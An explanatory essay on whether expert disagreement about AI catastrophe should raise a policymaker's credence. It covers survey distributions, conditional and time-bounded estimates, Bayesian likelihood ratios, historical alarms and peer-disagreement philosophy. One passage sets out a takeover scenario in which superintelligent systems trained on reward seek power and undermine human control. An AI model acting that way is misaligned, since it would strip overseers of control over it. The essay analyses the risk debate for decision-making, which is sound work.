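# Expert Disagreement About AI Takeover as Evidence for Policymakers

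## What the experts disagree about, and by how much

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Others who know the technology well find this very improbable. Both groups often state their views as probabilities, which range from almost zero to almost one. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of such an outcome at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

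A policymaker who cannot judge the technical arguments about AI takeover must still decide what to spend or forbid because of the risk. She can see that informed people disagree widely about how likely takeover is, and she may wonder whether that disagreement alone is a reason to raise her own estimate.

Experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophe is, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. AI takeover is the route to catastrophe in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. The concerned camp is the informed people who think AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and the skeptical camp is the informed people who think it is very unlikely.

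### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.1, or 10%, that a bridge has a hidden crack. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), so the engineer's odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Log-odds are zero at a credence of 50% and negative below that.

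Log-odds are useful because percentages hide differences between small probabilities. Going from 1% to 0.1% divides the odds by about ten, as going from 10% to 1% roughly does, even though it is a change of less than one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, the two steps are nearly the same length (2.3 and 2.4). When the possible loss is enormous, a tenfold difference in its probability matters a good deal, even if both probabilities are close to zero.

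The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an ultrasonic test sets off an alarm on 60% of cracked bridges and 20% of uncracked ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 3. To update the odds that a bridge is cracked, the engineer uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, and multiplies the old odds by this ratio. Odds of 1/9 become 1/3, a credence of 25%. In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition, and −2.2 plus 1.1 gives −1.1. If the alarm went off equally often on cracked and uncracked bridges, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the engineer would learn nothing from it.

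### Three questions that sound like one

Should the experts' disagreement worry the policymaker? Suppose her credence in AI catastrophe is 5% before she hears from any expert. It would fall to 0.5% if they all told her AI was safe, and rise to 40% if they all told her it was dangerous. But they are split, and she settles at 4%.

In this example, the experts' disagreement lowers her credence slightly, from 5% to 4%. Whether that is higher than agreement would have produced depends on what the experts would have agreed on. Her 4% is eight times what a reassuring consensus would have left her with, and a tenth of what an alarming one would have. Someone who tells her that the split is worrying may be right because they are comparing it only with a reassuring consensus, but she could take the remark to mean that her starting estimate was too low.

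Disagreement might change what a policymaker should do even if it doesn't change her credence. Suppose every engineer gives one bridge a 5% chance of having a hidden crack, while for a second bridge half the engineers say 0% and half say 10%. She might reasonably hold a credence of 5% for each bridge but pay for another inspection of only the second, because some of the engineers must be mistaken about that bridge and an inspection could reveal which.

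### The spread in the surveys

One of the largest surveys of AI researchers is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025. In its general question on this subject, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very nearly the definition of AI catastrophe given above. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution of the 1,321 answers. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%.

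The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up, so "what the average researcher thinks" could refer to two quite different numbers. Taken literally, an answer of zero means that no evidence could change the researcher's mind, because multiplying odds of 0 by any likelihood ratio still gives 0. Few researchers can have meant that. Most of the zeros are probably small numbers that people rounded down, and on the log-odds scale the difference between 0.5% and one in a million is large.

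A policymaker who asks a chatbot the same question will not see this spread, and may therefore think the experts agree. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers and got a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the narrow range plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written.

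A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The outcome in question was a catastrophe, brought about by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. LEAP asked for forecasts under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

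| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures in the table are medians, and individual experts differed. But the medians range from less than one in a thousand to one in ten because the same panel was answering slightly different questions, not because its members disagreed.

### Outcomes, deadlines and conditions

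The same caution applies to the numbers individual researchers gave in autumn 2026. In early September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of racing toward AI systems they would struggle to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly supported Coxon. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger believes AI "could kill all humans" and puts the probability above 10% within the next decade. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was then joining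 its nonprofit board, published figures of 4% and 15%. In October, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a figure of about 50%.

These estimates are for different outcomes. Hubinger and Nanda mean extinction. Christiano's figures, from a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), are for a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", after which, he adds, most people could die. Someone could consistently think loss of control much more likely than extinction. LEAP's threshold differs from both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity and allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. By that standard, LEAP asked about a catastrophic risk and the 2023 survey about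 an existential one. Neither outcome includes the other, since a war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would count only for LEAP, and a bloodless, permanent AI takeover only for the 2023 survey.

Results from LEAP's own panel show how much the choice of outcome can matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70%. On this milder outcome, the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group.

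Estimates can also differ because they cover different periods. Christiano's 4% is for one year and his 15% is for three. A constant 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so the longer estimate implies a higher risk in the second and third years, about 6% each. As an illustration, if the risk stayed at 6% a year after that, the total would reach about 45% after ten years, close to Irving's 50%. Christiano made no such projection, and Irving was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Still, a twelvefold gap between estimates can come almost entirely from the length of the periods they cover.

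In November, Christiano said on a podcast that takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported the remark under a headline that seems to more than double the September figure of 4%. The estimate may have risen, since Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month as a reason for a change of view. But his remark is also compatible with 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% in log-odds, though not in percentage points. People who compare risks by their ratios would describe a 4% risk as Christiano did.

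The easiest of these differences to miss is that some estimates are conditional. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the research groups most concerned about AI, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Someone who accepted that figure, but saw a 50% chance of a response that removed the danger altogether, would put the overall chance of extinction at about 45%. Hubinger's figure may also be conditional. The post that Axios quotes states it without conditions, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presents it as the chance without proper safeguards and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low.

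| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, median, in Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| LEAP, median expert | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 | 2% or 10% |
| Hubinger, in Axios | All humans dead | Ten years | Possibly a lack of safeguards | Over 10% |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | One or three years | None | 4% or 15% |
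| MIRI | Extinction | None | No aggressive policy response | Over 90% |

Experts who disagree about the speed of AI progress can appear to disagree about its danger. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, two experts could both accept LEAP's median figures for 2100, and so agree on the danger in each case, yet reach different overall estimates. An expert who is 90% sure of rapid progress would estimate 9.2%, while one who is 90% sure of slow progress would estimate 2.8%.

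Forecasts that depend on policy are especially awkward for a policymaker, because her own decision is part of what the experts are forecasting. Some of LEAP's forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity because they expected earlier warning events to trigger protective mandates. A low estimate based on this expectation is no reason to withhold the mandates. She would do better to ask each expert for two estimates, one assuming that governments act and one assuming that they do not.

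### What remains

Some of the remaining distance may be noise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. Christiano says the September numbers express subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that would yield precise or stable estimates. Irving also disclaims precision, and uses the 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) to highlight that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved and will probably stay so until it is too late to change course. That figure is therefore partly a description of the state of the debate, which bears directly on the policymaker's problem. When figures are this imprecise, the difference between 10% and 15% is hardly worth discussing, but the difference between 50% and 0.1%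 still is.

Not all surveys of experts measure probability. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and one of the questions was what worried them most about AI. The team concluded from the replies that the existential threat was not a prominent concern, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with a median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about something more certain or more immediate.

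Researchers can also want a slowdown without thinking catastrophe likely, since 5% is a high probability for the death or permanent subjection of everyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Their answers can't be compared directly with those from the 2023 survey, because the two surveys did not question the same people and views may have hardened in between.

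These disagreements stem from a dispute about what AI can do. Christiano argues that AI systems may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers, which would produce the next improvement faster. Within six months of full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligent systems. Because developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, these systems might pursue reward by seeking power and undermining human control.

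The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman rejects the first step. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay from October, Klainerman (2026) argues that the existing examples of self-improvement all work on particular components, toward objectives that humans supply, and "do not come close to demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". The essay compares the task to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. Klainerman also argues that great discoveries require new concepts, and that nobody can say what numerical objective would lead an optimizing program from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. These arguments leave Klainerman "skeptical of predictions that AGI [artificial general intelligence] is around the corner".

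The comparison with the living cell shows that assembling a self-sustaining process can be very hard, but not that assembling this one is. The argument about new concepts would be stronger if Christiano's scenario required AI systems to have ideas comparable to relativity, but it may only require them to do the ordinary work of AI researchers, faster and in very large numbers. Klainerman expects that major improvements in AI will need new ideas, and that humans will go on supplying them for the foreseeable future. This is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute, and clearer definitions would not resolve it. The disagreement is also partly about timing. Klainerman denies that the danger is near and gives no probability for the century.

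The Forecasting Research Institute had a concerned group and a skeptical group debate the same outcome with the same deadline, AI catastrophe by 2100. After the debate, their median forecasts were 20% and 0.12%, respectively, which differ by a factor of roughly 200 in odds. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not.

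## When a split among experts is evidence of danger

A policymaker in neither camp can learn from the experts' dispute without deciding who is right, because such a dispute may be more likely to arise if AI is dangerous than if it is safe.

UnHerd's *AI's 1930s moment* (2025) compares AI with nuclear physics in the early 1930s. By 1909, the radiochemist Frederick Soddy had argued that splitting the atom could release enough energy to power cities or blow them up. Ernest Rutherford had shown that splitting lithium nuclei does release energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it produced. In 1933 he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". An educated layperson could not tell who was right. The essay concludes that she should have been very uncertain, and therefore a bit scared, and that people today should feel the same about AI.

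Soddy was right, which makes the comparison persuasive, but a single case cannot show how often the worried expert is right. To conclude that disagreement should raise a policymaker's credence, one needs three premises:

- Most technologies have no informed camp that predicts catastrophe.
- Such a camp is more likely to form if the danger is real.
- The existence of a skeptical camp does not fully cancel this evidence.

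### Expert opinions as data

All three premises are claims about the probability of certain patterns of expert opinion. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) works out how a decision maker can use such claims. She treats the experts' opinions as observations, as the engineer treats the alarm from an ultrasonic test, and multiplies her odds by their likelihood ratio.

Supra-Bayesianism, as *Mixing Expert Opinion* defines it, is the view that a person should update on expert testimony by conditionalization, as she would on any other evidence. She treats an expert's probability as evidence rather than adopting it or averaging it with other people's. If an engineer gives every bridge a 20% chance of a hidden crack, whether or not it has one, the likelihood ratio of that answer is 1 and she can ignore it. If an engineer almost always answers 1%, an answer of 3% could be alarming.

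The hard part is finding the likelihoods. As Ouchi (2004) explains in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion*, written for the World Bank, the decision maker needs the probability of the experts' answers taken together. She could multiply their separate likelihoods if the experts had formed their opinions independently. But people who share a field or training partly repeat one another, so multiplying would count the same evidence many times. It is simpler to treat the whole pattern of opinion as one observation.

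### A worked example

Suppose that expert opinion can take only three forms, consensus alarm, a split, or consensus calm, and that the policymaker puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% before hearing from the experts. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented, but they reflect the three premises.

| What the experts think | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her credence afterwards |
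|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus alarm | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 5.7% |
| Split | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Consensus calm | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.14% |

To see where the 2.4% comes from, imagine 10,000 worlds that she could not have told apart from ours before she consulted anyone. Catastrophe is coming in 100 of them, and the experts are split in 60 of those. The experts are also split in 2,475 of the 9,900 worlds where no catastrophe is coming. That makes 2,535 worlds with a split, and catastrophe is coming in 60 of these, or 2.4%.

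With these numbers, the split raises her credence from 1% to 2.4%, which is less than half of what consensus alarm would have produced and about 16 times what consensus calm would have produced. But 2.4% is still far below the concerned camp's figures. For a split to take her from 1% to 20%, it would have to be about 25 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Even if a real danger were certain to divide the experts, she would have to believe that a harmless technology divides them only 4% of the time.

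### Why some other answer must be reassuring

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned women as witches. They treated a wicked life as evidence of guilt, and a good life as evidence of guilt too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to illustrate a rule of probability. A person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might have after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

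The policymaker in the example expected consensus alarm with a probability of 5.25%, a split with 25.35% and consensus calm with 69.4%. The weighted average of her three possible credences is

0.0525 × 5.71% + 0.2535 × 2.37% + 0.694 × 0.144% = 0.3% + 0.6% + 0.1% = 1%

This must be true because sorting the 10,000 imaginary worlds by what the experts think does not change the number in which catastrophe is coming, which is still 30 + 60 + 10 = 100.

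A split can therefore raise her credence only if some other pattern of opinion, here consensus calm, would have lowered it. Someone reasons like Spee's judges if they regard consensus alarm as proof of danger and a split as a bad sign, but would have explained away consensus calm as complacency.

There is also a limit to how much a split can raise her credence. Catastrophe together with a split cannot be more probable than catastrophe alone, so her credence after learning of the split can't exceed her earlier credence divided by the probability she gave to a split. In the example, the limit is 1%/0.2535, or about 3.9%. If she had been 95% sure that the experts would disagree, perhaps because she thinks experts disagree about everything, the limit would be about 1.05%, and the news could hardly raise her credence.

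The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same arithmetic to future changes of mind. Someone who now puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. Skeptics who expect future evidence to make them worried should already be more worried.

### Are camps like this rare?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is striking because nobody in that position talks like this. Most technologies have no group of informed people who expect disaster.

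But the relevant comparison is with harmless technologies that are also new, powerful and poorly understood, not with ones like airliners and washing machines. The policymaker knew AI had these features before she consulted any expert, so her starting credence of 1% should already reflect them. If experts split over half of these comparable harmless technologies, rather than a quarter as in the example, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and her credence rises only to 1.2%.

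A 10% probability of doom may not mean the same thing from an AI researcher as it would from the head of safety at Boeing. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Boeing's head of safety would base it on tests and accident records. An AI researcher who says 10% mainly to express ignorance might say it whether or not the danger was real, which makes the statement weaker evidence of danger.

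### Would the experts be split anyway?

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, includes an argument from expert opinion. It notes that the median members of relevant expert groups often put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at figures such as 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts also gives the main objection, which is that, as far as it knows, none of these groups has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A commenter discussing the list on the forum LessWrong added that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI, and that slightly rewording a survey question changed their forecasts of its arrival by 20 years.

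If the experts had no insight, each pattern of opinion would be as likely with a real danger as without one, and the policymaker could ignore them. The lack of a track record doesn't show that they have no insight, since nobody can yet have a record on events decades ahead. But a split can be uninformative even if the experts have some insight. Suppose their temperaments and employers would divide them 60% of the time whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Suppose also that if none is coming, consensus alarm still has a probability of 0.05, which leaves 0.35 for consensus calm. The likelihood ratio of a split is then 0.60/0.60, or 1, so the policymaker's credence stays at 1%.

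Her credence would still have risen to 5.7% if the experts had all been alarmed, and it would have fallen to 0.29% if they had all been calm. The split leaves it unchanged, at more than three times the lower figure.

A split could even be evidence against danger. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement on the website If Anyone Builds It to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, points out that practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. If real dangers usually produce that kind of agreement, a split among AI experts is reassuring. For instance, a policymaker might start with a 1% credence in catastrophe and expect a split 25% of the time when catastrophe is coming and 50% of the time when it is not. Seeing a split should then lower her credence to about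 0.5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the split as a sign that AI is an immature field. They accept that immaturity usually suggests safety, since physicists who still argued about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But they argue that AI is different because developers grow AI systems by training them and do not understand their inner workings. Developers can therefore make the systems more powerful without first settling their disagreements.

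This is a good reason not to be reassured by the split, but a weaker reason to be alarmed by it. Researchers in an immature field would probably disagree about a harmless technology too, so immaturity makes a split more likely whether or not the technology is dangerous, which brings the split's likelihood ratio closer to 1. Immaturity may itself be dangerous, but the policymaker can observe it directly, since developers admit that they do not fully understand their systems. Once she has taken that into account, the disagreement adds little further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the disagreement does not establish their thesis, and recommend that readers assess the arguments.

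### Does the skeptical camp cancel the concerned one?

Suppose that a concerned camp is three times as likely to exist if the danger is real, and that a skeptical camp is three times as likely to exist if it is not. The likelihood ratios are then 3 and 1/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, these ratios multiply to 1 and the evidence cancels out. One camp outweighs the other only if its opinion depends more closely on the truth.

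People on each side have offered reasons to discount the other. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher writing in New Scientist says they once assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher had come to believe that the main reasons were cultural and historical. If that is correct, AI researchers would tend to be calm even about a dangerous technology, so their calm is weak evidence of safety.

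In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen discounts the concerned camp. He observes that destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easier to tell than one in which everything holds together. He adds that the longer people speculate about an open future, the more pessimistic they become. On this account, some people would have talked themselves into alarm even if AI were harmless.

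Both explanations could be true. If they are, neither camp's existence is strong evidence, and neither is the split. To show that the concerned camp outweighs the skeptical one, one would have to show that the skeptics are more biased than the concerned experts, not just that they are biased.

### What past alarms can tell her

History might offer better estimates of how likely experts are to split when a danger is real and when it isn't. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg convened a group of scientists to discuss recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they published an open letter that July requesting a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all observed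 the moratorium. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers were excited about the technique but terrified of accidentally creating diseases. Twenty years later, no epidemic had resulted, and Berg and Singer (1995) described the conference in *The recombinant DNA controversy* as the beginning of "an exceptional era for science".

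Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to restrict the gases.

The warning about recombinant DNA looks mistaken and the warning about CFCs looks correct, but neither is easy to score. Biologists worked under safety rules after Asilomar, and the rules may have prevented an accident. The damage to the ozone layer was real, but governments acted before it became a global catastrophe. A policymaker who counts an alarm as correct only if the catastrophe happened would count the CFC warning as false. The dispute between Soddy and Rutherford is hard to score for the same reason. Soddy was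 right that atomic bombs were possible, and they destroyed two cities, but they have not so far destroyed civilization.

The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) announced a well-known collection of cases, including ozone and "mad cow" disease. The agency's second report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, acknowledges that in most of the cases in the two reports, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Anyone who used such a list to estimate how reliable warnings are would conclude that they are nearly always right.

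Critics of regulation have compiled the opposite kind of list. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) searched the literature for alleged cases of governments regulating a minor or nonexistent risk, to find out which were authentic. The European Environment Agency's second report examined 88 such allegations, which Irish Environment discusses under the heading "False claims about false positives". These cases are no more representative than the ignored warnings, because people collected them to show that regulators overreact. Disputes that faded away are unlikely to appear on either list.

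The record is further biased for extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a case in which a prediction of extinction came true. This weakens the argument in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that estimates of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero" because humanity has never gone extinct. The record contains both true and false alarms from informed people, but we can't tell from it whether the likelihood ratio of a split is nearer to 1 or to 3.

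### Two wrong conclusions from uncertainty

With likelihoods this uncertain, a policymaker might conclude that nobody knows anything about the risk. Some people then infer that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, which Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. He introduced the term in 2023, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, to criticize Cowen, who had recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, but that uncertainty would be no reason to relax.

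Alexander considers three better arguments that might lie behind Cowen's. One is that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, so the base rate of fatal ones is near zero. Alexander replies that about a dozen times, a humanlike species has given rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out. That history is rough, but it shows that the base rate depends on what AI is compared with, and Cowen gives no reason to compare it with past inventions rather than past species.

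Another argument relies on counting scenarios, which is an unreliable way to estimate probability. Giving extinction a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes of AI assumes that all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more outcomes. Catastrophe could also happen in many ways. Thirty mutually exclusive routes to it, each with a probability of 0.5%, would add up to 15%.

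The remaining argument is that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had studied the question yet.

Cowen's essay is stronger on what to do. He supports constructive work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that the world is leaving a long period of stability in any case, so staying on the ground is not an option. This answer could be right even if catastrophe were fairly likely, so it does not show that catastrophe is unlikely.

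The opposite mistake is to infer a probability of 50% from uncertainty. Alexander comes close to recommending this, writing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. That does no harm in Alexander's example, "are bloxors greeblic?", because the question is meaningless. But AI catastrophe is a meaningful possibility, and the probability it gets under this rule depends on how one divides up the alternatives. Catastrophe gets 50% if the only other option is no catastrophe, but a third if the other options are great prosperity and something in between. A policymaker who gave AI, a pandemic and nuclear war each a 50% chance of being the first thing to wipe out humanity would have probabilities that add up to 150%.

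Alexander's estimate for AI was 33%, after much thought, and he asks Cowen to make a specific case for a lower one. That is fair, but anyone who proposes 50% needs a specific case too, and the existence of two camps is not one. In the worked example, the policymaker moved from 1% to 2.4% after learning that the experts were split.

Uncertainty and evidence of danger can also change people's risk estimates in different directions. In a LessWrong discussion of Cowen's essay, one commenter argued that radical uncertainty about the safety of AI should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. A likelihood ratio of 2.4 would instead make both more pessimistic, raising an estimate of 1% to 2.4% and an estimate of 50% to 71%. The claim that disagreement should make everyone less sure therefore needs a separate defense from the claim that it is a sign of danger.

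### Counting the same split twice

The worked example assumes that the policymaker's starting credence of 1% doesn't already reflect what the experts think. If she arrived at 1% after years of hearing that they disagree, she has already made the update and should not make it again. If she updated every time she heard about the split, she could go from 1% to 2.4% after a newspaper article, to 5.5% after a briefing, and to 12% after a committee hearing, although she had learned only one fact.

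In September 2026, it was easy to mistake the split among experts for new evidence. Axios reported that millions of people discovered that week that leading AI researchers routinely debate the risk of human extinction, after Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. A policymaker who had read the surveys already knew about the split, and Axios noted that influential figures such as Hinton and Elon Musk had given similar estimates before. She should respond only to what she did not already know or expect. If a prominent skeptic joined the concerned camp, for example, that would be new evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

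She can also double count by treating the experts' arguments and their opinions as separate evidence. AI Impacts warns that the ten arguments on its list often do not rely on independent evidence. This applies especially to expert opinion, because many of the experts are worried because of the other nine. If she has already raised her credence after reading those arguments, learning that experts find them convincing should raise it much less, though still a little, since the experts may be better judges of the arguments than she is.

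An expert's estimate may already account for disagreement among experts. Hinton's usual estimate is between 10% and 20%, but *If Anyone Builds It* reports that his independent personal assessment is above 50%. If the lower figure already allows for colleagues who disagree, a policymaker who adjusts it for the same disagreement counts those colleagues twice. She could avoid this by asking each expert what they would estimate if they did not know what anyone else thought.

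## What the philosophy of peer disagreement says to an outsider

So far the policymaker has treated the experts' opinions as data. Each expert, however, already has an opinion and must decide whether to change it on learning that other well-informed people disagree. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally likely to be right about it. The policymaker is not a peer of either camp, but the philosophers' arguments bear on whether the camps should have moved toward each other, and on what she should conclude given that they have not.

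### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as confident as usual. Christensen concludes that the friend who got $43 should become less sure of it, and should probably treat the two answers as about equally likely.

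Christensen reaches a similar conclusion about questions of judgment. Suppose two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Unless one of them has some special advantage, each should move toward the other's estimate.

Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move one's credence toward the peer's. In its strongest form, the equal weight view, a person gives a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defines the equal weight view more generally, to cover advisers who are not peers. When an adviser disagrees with me, my probability that I am right should equal the probability I would have given to my being right before I thought the question through, supposing that we would disagree in these circumstances. This probability is 50% for a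 peer and lower for an adviser who knows much more than I do.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch a long series of horse races and disagree about who won 100 of them. Suppose one friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time they disagreed. She could then conclude that the other had made about 70 of the 100 mistakes and was clearly the worse judge. But she has only compared the other friend's answers with her own, without checking any results, and Elga thinks it absurd that this could show her to be the better judge.

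### Does the original evidence still count?

The main objection to the equal weight view is that it makes the evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) imagines two peers who study the same evidence and arrive at credences of 0.8 and 0.2, when the evidence in fact supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, so the one who reasoned well must move as far as the one who reasoned badly. In another case, two peers hold credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.3. They learn of each other's credences and both move to 0.8. The equal weight view would count this as reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a high credence before they met.

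Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, which says that what two peers should believe after sharing their opinions depends on both the original evidence and how each of them responded to it. Sometimes the original evidence is so strong that a peer's opinion hardly matters. As more peers form opinions independently, their opinions come to matter more than the original evidence.

A defender of equal weight can reply that the person who reasoned badly feels just as sure as the person who reasoned well, so neither can use the fact that one of them is right. Kelly answers that someone who correctly recognizes what the evidence supports usually has a better justification for thinking so than someone who is mistaken about it, even if both feel equally sure. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* accepts that people should respond to their total evidence, but argues that following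 the equal weight view is a way of doing so.

Steadfast views allow people to keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. The best argument for them is that when two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at most one has judged it correctly, and it seems odd that this person should have to change their mind because the other made a mistake. Kelly defended such a view in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005), but later gave more weight to peers' opinions. One of Kelly's later cases shows why. A mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, but colleague after colleague independently declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain that the proof is valid. And if the verdicts together should lower the mathematician's confidence, the first should have lowered it a little.

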